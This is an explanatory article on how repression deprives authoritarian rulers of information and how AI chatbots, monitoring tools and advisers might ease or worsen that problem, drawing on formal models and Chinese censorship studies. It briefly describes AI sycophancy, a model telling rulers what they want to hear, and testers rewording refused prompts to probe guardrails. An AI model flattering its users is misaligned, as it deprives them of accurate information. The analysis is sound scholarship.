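# How authoritarian governments' information problems shape what they want AI aligned to

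## Why repression costs rulers information, and where AI comes in

Authoritarian governments punish people for criticising them, so they hear less criticism than their subjects would like to make. Rulers therefore do not know how many people oppose them or which of their officials are failing. Political scientists studied this problem long before it involved artificial intelligence (AI). Governments now have to decide what AI systems may tell the public and what the same technology should tell the government. Alignment means making an AI system act as some person, group or rule intends. An authoritarian ruler who wants an aligned AI has conflicting goals, because he wants his critics to be quiet but also wants to know what they think. Some writers expect AI to give rulers the knowledge they lack, while others expect it to mislead them further or to leave them with a machine they cannot trust.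 Most of the evidence comes from China, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to other dictatorships.

The usual illustration of the problem is the last public speech of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled Communist Romania since 1965. On 21 December 1989, after several days of protest in Timișoara, he called a mass meeting in the centre of Bucharest. About 100,000 people attended, according to the Romanian public broadcaster's collection on Google Arts & Culture. The regime had bused people in and told them where to stand, when to applaud and what to sing, according to *Video of Ceausescu's Last Speech, December 1989*, an entry in the Making the History of 1989 archive. Just over a minute into the speech, people in the crowd began to scream and jeer. Ceaușescu stopped talking and stared, and his wife Elena wondered aloud whether there was an earthquake. State television was carrying the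 speech live, and viewers saw the disturbance begin before censors cut the broadcast. The couple fled by helicopter the next day, and a firing squad shot them on 25 December.

Ceaușescu knew about Timișoara, where he had already sent the army. His mistake concerned Bucharest, and a crowd that his own party had picked.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this predicament its name. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that a ruler cannot use force or money to find out whether people really worship him or only act as if they do because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else. The Greek cities took to sending Nero every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Threatened subjects avoid saying anything that might displease the ruler, so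 the more he threatens them, the less he knows about what they think, and the more insecure he ought to feel as a result. Wintrobe (2001), in a summary titled *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, added that repression is therefore never enough by itself, and that dictators who last also keep the real loyalty of some groups while they repress others.

Harsher repression does not always make a ruler less safe. In setting up a formal model of the problem in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out that secret police also stop revolts directly, and that this protection may outweigh the ruler's loss of information.

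Wintrobe's argument needs an account of why people hide their views so thoroughly and then stop hiding them all at once. The economist Timur Kuran had supplied one nine years earlier. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the term preference falsification for saying in public something other than what one privately believes, because honesty is costly. In his model each person has a private preference x and a public one y, on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). The person chooses the y that gives the highest value of

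V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the rewards minus the punishments for taking a public stand, and it rises as more people take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The formula leaves out any hope of changing the government, because one person's stand hardly affects the outcome. Under these assumptions, each person supports the government in public until the opposition looks big enough, then switches. Those who dislike the government most switch first.

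An invented example shows why this is so hard on a ruler. Ten people on a quiet street dislike the government. One will protest once he sees one other protester, the next needs to see two, the next three, and so on up to ten. When a stranger shouts a slogan, the boldest resident joins in, the two of them bring out the next, and soon all ten are outside. If the boldest resident were slightly more timid and also needed to see two protesters, nobody would join the stranger. The street would look the same before the shout in both cases, so a policeman would report calm either way.

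Kuran collected cases in which nobody saw the revolution coming. Louis XVI regarded the French middle class as his strongest support. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed the strikes in the capital as a hooligan movement. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study judged his position very secure, and the following spring Ayatollah Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would probably survive. Khomeini's doubts show that preference falsification misleads the opposition as well as the ruler. That ignorance protects the ruler while it lasts, but in Bucharest the live broadcast ended it for everyone in the same few minutes.

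### Where the information gets lost

A ruler can lose information in three distinct ways: citizens hide their views, officials hide bad results, and advisers hide bad news. The last two happen inside his own government, so he can fail to learn even facts that citizens have not hidden.

Kuran analysed citizens, but officials have a different motive for hiding information, which is to protect their careers. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, argues that wherever a number affects an official's prospects, someone will doctor it. China's government grades local officials partly on how much protest happens in their area, according to King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. This rewards officials for preventing protests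 and also for concealing them. Provincial propaganda offices in China have also tried to bury local news that could hurt provincial officials' careers, and any news they bury is harder for Beijing to find too.

Some information is lost among the people who speak to the ruler in person. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write in *Authoritarian Institutions*, a survey of the research, that dictators end up "almost as a rule" in an informational vacuum, among subordinates who are loyal and incompetent. Ministries, committees and intelligence services that collect and sift information in a democracy fail to do so under a dictator, often because of how he set them up. But bad advice cannot fully explain what rulers miss. The CIA had no reason to flatter the Shah of Iran and did not depend on his courtiers, yet it was as wrong as he was. Much of what they both missed was probably what ordinary Iranians would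 not say aloud.

The distinction matters because fixing one kind of information loss may not fix the others. A confidential opinion poll run from the capital bypasses the county official who would have made the results look better, but it does not make respondents more candid if they suspect that the pollster works for the police.

### How rulers try to make up for it

Rulers have long worked on this problem. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read, and petition systems for complaints to the state. Both help a ruler learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public. A fall in petitions is also informative, since it can mean that people have given up on the government. King and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Martin Dimitrov arguing that regimes collapse when people stop bringing their grievances to the state. They also cite several scholars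 who think that rulers may welcome small protests over narrow issues, because these show which communities are unhappy while there is still time to respond.

Elections can also give a ruler information, provided that he does not expect to lose them. Egorov and Sonin list gathering information among dictators' reasons for holding elections, along with disciplining bureaucrats and projecting strength. A ruler can control how much an election reveals by admitting or excluding observers and by letting some opposition candidates onto the ballot. Gehlbach and colleagues argue that winning such a vote can persuade opponents that the ruler is popular, even when some such victories are produced by fraud. They add that Ceaușescu arguably had no such way to persuade his opponents.

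*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) presents a mathematical model of a regime that can choose how much investigative reporting to permit. Reporting on corrupt or incompetent local officials helps the regime govern better and so stay in power. But if discontent is widespread, every reader learns from the same reports that others are angry too, which makes a coordinated uprising more likely. Under some conditions, the regime does best by letting journalists investigate lower officials and adjusting the amount of reporting to the level of social tension. In an extension of the model, when more information escapes the regime's control, for instance through the internet, the regime may respond by giving the press less freedom.

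Scholars call this pattern selective censorship. The government tolerates some criticism because it informs the ruler, but blocks speech that helps people organise. Lorentzen's model shows that such a policy could make sense. The best-known test of whether a real government follows it comes from China.

### What Chinese censors deleted in 2011

Chinese censorship in 2011 relied largely on people reading posts by hand, so Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts could use software to collect most posts before the censors reached them. During the first half of that year, the software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites and later checked whether each post was still there. The main collection held 3,674,698 posts in 85 topic areas, from dissidents and protests to video games, and the team drew 127,283 of them at random for closer analysis. The censors deleted about 13% of all posts.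 In the three cases the team timed, most deletions came within 24 hours.

Deletion rates were only slightly higher for the topics that the team had rated most sensitive beforehand, at 24% compared with 17% and 16% in the other two groups, which suggests that the censors were not mainly targeting sensitive subjects. Timing was far more informative. The team looked for bursts, days when the number of posts on a topic jumped far above its normal level, and found 87. They traced every burst to a real event and sorted the events into five kinds: those with collective-action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy, and other news. Two coders working independently agreed on 86 of the 87.

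Collective-action potential is how much a message helps people organise, whatever its political direction. King and colleagues used a cautious measure, counting only events that involved protests or crowds, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests before. The share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points above the topic's usual rate during bursts of posts about such events. It fell by 1 point during bursts about government policy and by 4 points during bursts about other news.

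The team then compared posts that attacked the state with posts that defended it. For three collective-action events (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man whose home the state had demolished), the censors removed around 80% of both kinds. For three policy topics, including the one-child policy and corruption, they removed around 10% of both. They left up a post that accused the government of Yulin city of shameless greed and said its officials all had mistresses, but removed one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the state's compensation for demolished homes. They also targeted a false rumour in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protects people from radiation, which had nothing to do with the government but had sent crowds out to buy salt. Although the censors generally tolerated criticism of the state, they heavily deleted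 criticism of themselves throughout the six months of the study.

This is strong evidence about what the censors removed but weaker evidence about why. King and colleagues only speculate that the leadership learns about public opinion and failing officials from the criticism it tolerates. Their method also misses posts that keyword filters blocked and posts that people were too frightened to write. The unwritten posts matter most to a ruler worried about preference falsification. The data also predate Xi Jinping's leadership.

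Later work found that the kind of criticism matters more than these results suggest. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, ran a survey experiment with about 60 media professionals in China that distinguished complaints about performance, such as poor public services, from challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. The responses suggest that censors tend to allow performance complaints and block political challenges, and that a text combining the two is far more likely to be blocked. The sample was small, and the experiment measured survey answers rather than observed deletions. Still, in both studies, complaints about government performance often survive censorship, and these are the complaints a ruler can learn the most from.

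### How a language model gets its limits

A chatbot's makers can control what it writes at several stages. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions are good. The model picks up slants in that writing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that state-controlled media turn up in training collections and can tilt a model's answers towards the leaders and institutions those media promote.

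Someone also has to specify which questions the finished system should answer, how it should answer them, and what it should decline. This specification may be a published document, instructions to the people who grade answers, or a regulator's list of forbidden content. It reflects the choice of an alignment target, meaning whose wishes or which rules the system is meant to follow.

Developers apply the specification in post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other AI systems compare its answers, then adjust its weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the graders always prefer a refusal when someone asks about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the model will learn to refuse. It will probably also refuse some related questions that no grader considered, because training shapes a general tendency rather than storing a list of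 banned sentences.

Many companies also add filters, which are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block it if it breaks a rule. Liu and colleagues ran into one while testing Qwen, a Chinese model, when the platform returned an inspection error instead of an answer. Researchers use the word "guardrail" for both these filters and a model's trained habit of refusing, but a filter protects only the service that runs it, whereas anything the developer has trained into the weights is present in every copy. This difference matters a great deal for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

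Before a model's release, and often afterwards, testers ask it a fixed set of questions, count the refusals, and then reword the refused questions to see whether it answers. Outsiders can do this too. Liu and colleagues, for example, wrote requests that were identical except for the word for the government and the names of the cities, which were Chinese, American or invented. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the cities were Chinese. Counting only plain refusals can miss a lot, because a model may deflect, withholding help without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to an official complaints office.

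Researchers studying refusals have to ask the AI questions themselves, because only the user sees a refusal. The 2011 study could count deleted posts because they leave gaps that others can find.

### Chatbots, monitoring tools and advisers

An authoritarian state can use such a model in at least three ways: as a chatbot for the public, as a tool for monitoring the public, and as an adviser to officials and the ruler. What counts as good behaviour differs with each use. Suppose a county government has seized farmland and the villagers are furious.

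A villager might ask a public chatbot for help with a letter of complaint, and then for help gathering the neighbours outside the county office. By the logic of selective censorship, the ruler should want the chatbot to write the letter, because he can learn about the county from it, but refuse to help with the gathering, because it might spread. The company that runs the chatbot gains nothing from what the ruler learns, and the authorities may punish it for an answer that goes too far. Liu and colleagues expect companies in that position to refuse too much, including requests for help with letters of complaint.

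A monitoring tool has to do nearly the reverse. The police or the censors give it thousands of posts and messages from the county and ask who is angry, how angry, and whether anyone is organising. Politeness and reticence are useless here because the tool has to recognise forbidden ideas, including those disguised as jokes or puns, and report them accurately to the state. Such tools already exist. Farrell describes a researcher who obtained a model that a Chinese social media company uses to score posts for political sensitivity.

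It is hard to decide whom an AI adviser should serve. The county chief might use one to draft his quarterly report to the province, and would be glad if it reduced the land seizures to a single vague sentence. The province and the leadership in Beijing need the full story. If the system does what its user wants, it will help the chief hide the problem, as a loyal clerk would have done. If it answers to the centre, it will report on the chief, who then has good reason to keep the facts from it. The ruler's own adviser carries another danger, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A model trained on people's approval tends to tell them what they want to hear.

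One underlying model can serve in all three roles, in which case it matters where the developer put the restrictions. A ministry that builds its monitoring tool on a public chatbot can switch off the filters. But if the developer trained refusals into the model's weights, the ministry gets those too, and its tool may avoid the subjects it is meant to monitor.

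## The case that AI gives rulers the knowledge they lack

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) argued that AI could turn the main weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships into a strength. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather both in one place. In the twentieth century, nobody at the centre could work through all that information fast enough to decide well, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

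AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, also works better with more data. Harari therefore expects a government that ignores privacy and collects everything about a billion people in one database to develop better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. He argues that a state would gain an immense lead in medical research if it ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records. Authoritarian governments' old habit of concentrating information would then become a "decisive advantage". Farrell rejects the argument and complained in 2023 that it had been distorting debate for five years.

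Processing power solves only part of the problem that Wintrobe described. A ruler who can analyse every public statement in the country still learns little if most of the statements are insincere. Harari suggests that technology may detect the feelings people hide. He imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that record their blood pressure and brain activity, so that the regime could send someone to a prison camp for feeling angry at a picture of Kim Jong Un.

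Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people whose disagreement is not explicit in anything they say or do. It could also find disloyal groups while they are still small.

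Kuran's theory of revolutions explains why such a list would be more useful to a ruler than an opinion poll. On the invented street where ten residents each wait to see a different number of protesters before joining, the police would need to detain only the boldest resident before the stranger shouted. The other nine each need to see at least two protesters, and they would see only the stranger, so they would stay indoors.

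No government is known to have anything like this. Harari presents Israeli surveillance of the West Bank as a working prototype, in which algorithms sift phone calls, posts and journeys so that surprisingly few soldiers can control about 2.5 million Palestinians. But collecting what people say is easier than understanding it. Harari reports that in October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!", which Facebook's software mistranslated as "Hurt them". Israeli forces arrested him, then released him once they realised the mistake.

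### Fewer people between the ruler and his subjects

AI might also help a ruler by replacing some of the people who work for him. Anyone who delegates a task faces what economists call a principal–agent problem, because the agent who does the work has his own interests and the principal who ordered it cannot watch everything the agent does. A Chinese official who conceals local protests to protect his career is one such agent.

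In an interview with her fellow political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Margaret Roberts, who worked on the 2011 study of Chinese censorship, said that a government can now use machines to sort the masses of information it collects. This makes it less dependent, she said, on humans whose incentives differ from its own. If a ministry in the capital had software to read every petition from a county, it would not need the county's summary. The benefit is greatest for material that reaches the centre directly, such as phone records or online posts, because a clerk who enters the county's figures can still falsify them.

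Amodei also argues that existing autocracies need humans to carry out repression, and that there are limits to how inhumane most humans are willing to be. AI-enabled autocracies would not have those limits. His starkest example is a swarm of armed drones that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds that professionally trained humans are more likely than such a swarm to object to unlawful orders.

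Amodei is warning about systems more powerful than those that existed when he wrote. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company competes with Chinese developers and he uses the argument to oppose selling advanced chips to China. But he lists democratic governments and AI companies, as well as autocracies, among those who might abuse the technology. Among autocracies, he worries mainly about China because most of the others have no companies that produce leading models.

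Harari and Amodei both describe machines that do what the ruler wants. In 2018, Harari wrote that AI would probably always obey its human masters, an assumption he later questioned.

Roberts does not expect AI to help only rulers. She thinks people will work out what the machines detect and stop doing it, as they did with online censorship, and that activists will use the same technology. Jennifer Pan, another of the 2011 researchers, told Truex that it is unclear whether AI will make information easier to sort, because the same models are producing so much more of it.

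### What ignorance costs a ruler

How much a ruler would gain from better information depends on what he does without it. Gehlbach and colleagues model that choice with two players, a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular or unpopular, and both start with the same estimate, p, of the chance that he is popular.

They then watch how the public behaves. A popular ruler always sees a show of support, but an unpopular one also sees it with probability q, because frightened people pretend to be supportive. q rises as the regime becomes more repressive.

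Next, the ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces in advance. Mobilising guarantees that he keeps power, but it is expensive. Keeping power without mobilising is worth 1 to him, and keeping it by mobilising is worth a smaller amount, π. This amount also rises with repression, since a repressive state already has the forces on its payroll and need not rely on conscripts of doubtful loyalty. Finally, the opposition sees whether he has mobilised and decides whether to challenge him, at a cost of k. It wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

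If the public shows discontent, both sides know that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises. After a show of support, both sides believe that he is popular with probability

belief = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If the ruler has not mobilised, the opposition challenges him when the chance that he is unpopular, 1 − belief, is greater than k. A ruler who expects a challenge mobilises if π is greater than the belief, which is also his chance of surviving if he does nothing.

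Some invented numbers show how the outcome changes with repression. Let p be 0.4 and k be 0.3.

- **Mild repression (q = 0.2).** After a show of support, the chance that the ruler is popular is 77%. The remaining 23% is too small to justify a challenge, so he keeps power without mobilising.
- **Moderate repression (q = 0.5, π = 0.5).** The belief falls to 57%, and the opposition now challenges. Since 0.57 is more than 0.5, the ruler gambles that the support is real, and he survives 57% of the time. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Ceaușescu as a ruler who lost this gamble.
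- **Harsh repression (q = 0.9, π = 0.8).** The belief is only 43%, and mobilising is cheap. The ruler mobilises and always survives, but 43% of the time he is paying to stop a threat that does not exist.

Ignorance therefore costs the moderately repressive ruler his safety, whereas the harsh one pays for it in unnecessary mobilisation.

In the model's moderate case, the best-designed managed election raises the ruler's chance of survival from 57% to 82%. A popular ruler wins every time and an unpopular one wins 57% of the time, which is just rare enough for the opposition to believe the result. In the harsh case, the best election would give the ruler only a 61% chance of survival, so he would still rather mobilise.

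### Adding an accurate informant

The following extension is this reference's own. Suppose that an AI privately tells the ruler whether he is popular and is always right. The opposition knows that he has this AI but cannot see its report. A popular ruler then never mobilises, because he would survive any challenge. An unpopular one can mobilise and receive π. After a show of support, the ruler's expected payoff becomes

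belief + (1 − belief)π

In the moderate case this is 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.79, compared with 0.57 without the AI. In the harsh case it is about 0.89, compared with 0.80.

This result must hold even though unpopular rulers have a reason to bluff. If unpopular rulers always mobilised, the opposition would infer that any ruler who didn't mobilise was popular, and would not challenge him. An unpopular ruler could then save money by not mobilising. But if unpopular rulers always did that, the opposition would go back to challenging rulers who hadn't mobilised.

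In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, an unpopular ruler bluffs just often enough to leave the opposition undecided about whether to challenge him, which is 57% of the time in the moderate case and 32% in the harsh one. If a ruler has not mobilised, the opposition challenges him with probability 1 − π, which is 50% in the moderate case and 20% in the harsh one. At those rates an unpopular ruler expects a payoff of π whether he bluffs or mobilises, so the formula holds.

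| After a show of support | Mild | Moderate | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the ruler is popular | 77% | 57% | 43% |
| Payoff without the AI | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Payoff with the AI | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Survival without the AI | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Survival with the AI | 100% | 88% | 96% |

The mildly repressive ruler gains nothing, because nobody was going to challenge him. The harsh ruler gains even though he becomes slightly less safe. Without the AI he always mobilised, but with it he doesn't have to when he is popular, and he sometimes takes a risk when he is not. In the moderate case, the managed election gives the ruler a payoff of 0.82, slightly more than the AI does, because convincing his opponents that he is popular helps him a little more than finding out whether he is.

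The AI also changes how much repression a ruler would choose. Suppose π is 0.2 in the mild regime, and the expected payoffs cover occasions when the public openly shows discontent as well as those when it shows support. Without the AI, moving from mild to moderate repression reduces the ruler's expected payoff from 0.62 to 0.55, because he loses so much information. With the AI, the same move raises it from 0.62 to 0.70. Once repression is past the mild stage, his expected payoff with the AI is p + (1 − p)π, which does not depend on q, the term for how many people are pretending. An accurate informant would therefore remove one of the few reasons a ruler has to limit repression. Gehlbach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about managed elections, which can also lead a ruler to choose more repression when building a repressive state is neither too easy nor too hard.

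*Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* (2026), a replication by an AI agent, re-derived the article's twelve formal results and found them all correct. It reports that the article's online appendix already includes a version in which the ruler receives a private signal of varying quality. Its main reservation is that a single measure of repressiveness sets both how much people pretend and how easily the ruler can mobilise. A real government might change one without the other, for instance by buying surveillance software without hiring more police.

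The whole gain depends on the AI's report containing information that the public display does not. If the software learned only from what people say in public, it might report that the ruler is popular whenever the crowd cheers. In the moderate case, the belief and his chance of survival would then both stay at 57%. An AI that flattered him would be just as useless. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained on censored speech can do any better. On this view of AI, the ruler needs a system that will report that he is unpopular even when everyone around him is applauding.

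It is less clear that the ruler needs to keep the answer secret. If the opposition also saw the report, an unpopular ruler in the moderate and harsh cases would always mobilise, and his expected payoff would be the same. Only the mildly repressive ruler would lose from a leak, because opponents who would otherwise have left him alone would challenge him unless he mobilised. But the model treats the opposition as a single actor, so it leaves out the danger in Kuran's account, which is that each discontented citizen finds out how many others there are.

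Amodei's obedient drones would affect a different part of the model, raising π by making repression cheaper. For a ruler who would otherwise mobilise every time, the informant is worth belief × (1 − π), the money he saves by not mobilising when he is popular. As π approaches 1, the informant's value approaches zero. A ruler whose army of machines cost nothing and was perfectly loyal could stay in power without knowing what anyone thought of him. He would still need honest information to govern well, such as which officials were stealing, but the model covers only his survival.

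### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on what happened when an authoritarian state bought an earlier kind of AI. It examines facial recognition in China, using data on AI companies, government purchases and social unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The incidents came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

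The economists found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas. It was harder to establish whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because places that buy a lot of cameras may differ from other places. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. When the weather favoured protest, there was less of it in places that had already bought more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the purchases suppressed unrest. They also found that the purchases helped the AI industry, and MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent while the country's capacity for innovation grows.

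This is good evidence that AI helped the Chinese authorities control protest in the 2010s. It is weaker evidence that AI helped them learn what people thought, because facial recognition can identify the people in a crowd without showing how many others agree with them. In the terms of the model, AI mainly made repression easier. The data also end before the spread of chatbots and language models that can summarise millions of messages, so they cannot be used to test Amodei's prediction about surveillance. And because GDELT relies on news reports, it misses protests that no outlet covered.

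The same result could even mean that the leadership ended up knowing less. If cameras keep people at home, the leadership loses the small protests that show which communities are unhappy, and cannot easily tell whether a quiet town is contented or afraid. The study used municipal procurement records, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, so many of the buyers were local. Local officials, whose careers suffer when people protest, had good reason to buy the technology whether or not Beijing learned anything from it.

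## The case that AI leaves rulers more deceived

AI that informs a ruler is useful only if it is accurate, and someone has to notice when it is not. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that dictatorships are badly placed to notice such errors. They expect machine learning to reinforce autocrats' ideologies and fantasies, and to hide the divisions in their societies from them until it is too late.

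### How errors come back as facts

The argument starts from how machine learning corrects itself. A program makes a guess, a scoring rule called an objective function rates it, and the program adjusts before guessing again. YouTube's software guesses which video will keep someone watching, and the viewer's next click shows whether the guess was right.

Wrong guesses are harder to correct when they change the data. The essay cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's example of software that sends more police to neighbourhoods with many past arrests. The extra police make more arrests, which seem to justify sending them.

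Suppose a city has two districts with equally many dissidents, and ten patrols that each arrest one dissident a month wherever they go. In the first month the police happen to send six patrols east and four west, so they make six arrests in the east and four in the west. From these arrests, the software estimates that 60% of the dissidents live in the east, and it recommends the same split again. The next month's arrests are again six and four, as it predicted. The police chief could compare forecasts with arrests for years without discovering the mistake. To find it, he would have to send out the patrols evenly for a while, or listen to an easterner who complained of unfair treatment.

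Democracies make this kind of mistake too, but the people it harms can protest and have some chance of redress, and opposition politicians and journalists gain by publicising it. An authoritarian government has silenced or frightened many of these critics. Farrell and colleagues argue that the leader's ideology then shapes what the software is for, what counts as a good result and how officials interpret it, so that the data reflect his prejudices back at him. With a language model, much of this could happen in post-training. If graders reward the answer that farmers welcome a new land policy, the model will learn to give that answer, and a minister may mistake it for independent confirmation.

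AI could also destroy information that rulers now receive. In 2011, Chinese human censors left up a good deal of criticism of officials, but software could remove such complaints as fast as people post them. Farrell and colleagues think Beijing will find it harder to tolerate this criticism as it puts more emphasis on social harmony and protecting senior officials. They also expect governments that flood their own internet with disinformation to lose track of what the public believes.

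The essay's real-world examples mostly involve people manipulating numbers. After the 2003 SARS epidemic, China built an online disease-reporting system. When a similar infection appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities punished the doctor who first reported it and kept announcing no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. Xi Jinping long presented his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. The leadership eventually found out in both cases. These examples show that officials can defeat a good reporting system, but neither involved an algorithm that misled the leadership by learning from its own results.

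### The calibration dilemma

A different objection applies even to software that has learned from good data. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that a system for predicting who is dangerous produces probabilities, so someone has to decide how high a person's score must be before the police act. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. They call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

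Much of the trouble arises because serious opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system is 99% accurate and one citizen in 10,000 is a genuine threat. Suppose this means that the system flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of everyone else. In a city of a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats, along with 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Only about 1% of the people flagged would be threats.

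Anastasopoulos told Gultasli, in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that people may become threats because the state has wrongly labelled them as threats. If that happened to one in a hundred of the 9,999, the city would gain about 100 new opponents, and the police would face about as many as they did at the start.

The police could raise the threshold. The table shows the results for an invented scoring system in which scores for threats and for other people follow two bell curves of equal width. The second row is the 99% case.

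| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught | Threats missed | Share of those flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 6 | 9% |
| 100 | 82 | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 65 | 35 | 87% |

On these assumptions the dilemma is real but fairly mild. With a strict threshold, the police catch 82 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag only 100 people in a city of a million, because the test separates the two groups very widely. A test that was 90% accurate would catch only 12 threats if the threshold were set to allow the same 100 false alarms. How much the dilemma hurts a ruler therefore depends on how accurate his software is, and Anastasopoulos and Lian give no measured accuracy for any government's system.

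China's algorithm rules offer some evidence that the government treats calibration as a bureaucratic task. Since March 2022 it has required major platforms to file details of recommendation algorithms that could affect public opinion, and to update the filings when the systems change. This shows that the state inspects the settings of commercial platforms, but not how the police choose their thresholds.

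The arithmetic also depends on what the ruler is looking for. If the police already have 200 suspects and half of them are guilty, the same test will be right about 99% of the people it flags. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule in tasks like this, such as confirming the identity of someone already on file. False alarms are also not a great problem for a ruler who wants to know how many people are discontented. If 30% of the million dislike the government, the system flags 297,000 of them correctly and 7,000 other people wrongly, and a statistician who knows the error rates can calculate the true total of 300,000. So the argument does little to weaken Amodei's prediction of a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, though false alarms remain a serious obstacle to finding the few people bold enough to protest first.

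But to estimate the error rates, the statistician needs to know what at least some citizens really think, and in a repressive state they have good reason not to tell him.

### Testing people twice

A government can respond to the false-alarm problem by testing the flagged people again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it will confirm 98 of the 99 threats and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent people. About half of the people still flagged would then be threats. A third such test would raise that share to about 99%, and the three tests together would miss only three of the original 100 threats.

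It is hard to design two tests whose mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the first test flags people who leave their phones at home and never write about politics, and the second uses the same phone records and messages. Both will flag a man who is merely frightened or whose phone is broken. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the innocent people on the list instead of 1%, about 5,000 of them would remain, and only about 2% of the people left on the list would be threats. A careful conspirator who had escaped the first test would probably escape the second as well. According to a study by Yang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), repression makes the shared records worse, because the more of it there is, the less information the training data contain.

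A police officer who visits a suspect or questions his neighbours collects new evidence, so human review comes closer to an independent test. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that alerts pile up waiting for review, and the government loses the speed and scale that made AI attractive.

The bottleneck gets worse the more often the government scans the population. At one hour per alert, reviewing the alerts from a single scan of a country of 1.4 billion people would take about 14 million hours, or nearly 8,000 officers working for a year. A large police state could manage that. If the government scanned everyone daily and got as many new alerts each time, it would need about 1.8 million officers working eight hours every day. A language model could review the files much faster, but it would use the same records that produced the alerts.

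### Citizens who adapt

A good test also gets worse with use if people work out what it detects and stop doing it, as Roberts expects. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention coded language, private chats and phones left at home. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some Russian activists wore make-up designed to confuse facial recognition. Software trained on last month's behaviour then searches for things people no longer do. The article treats this as a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Real opponents have the strongest reason to look like everybody else because they have the most to hide. In the bell-curve example, they could do a lot of damage by reducing the test's accuracy from 99% to 90%.

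Evasion also hurts the opposition. Organisers who give up their phones and speak in code reach fewer people, and discontented citizens who never hear of them cannot join them. So the ruler may be safer for the time being, even though he knows less.

A ruler may get a similar mixture of safety and ignorance by exaggerating what his software can do. Anastasopoulos argues in the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* that AI's real power for authoritarian leaders often lies in the belief that it sees everything. He and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard might be watching any inmate at any moment. People who believe the bluff censor themselves even when no one is monitoring them. They also pretend to be more loyal than they are, which in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues would make a show of support less informative.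 If people see the system make obvious mistakes, they may quickly stop fearing it.

### The end of zero-Covid

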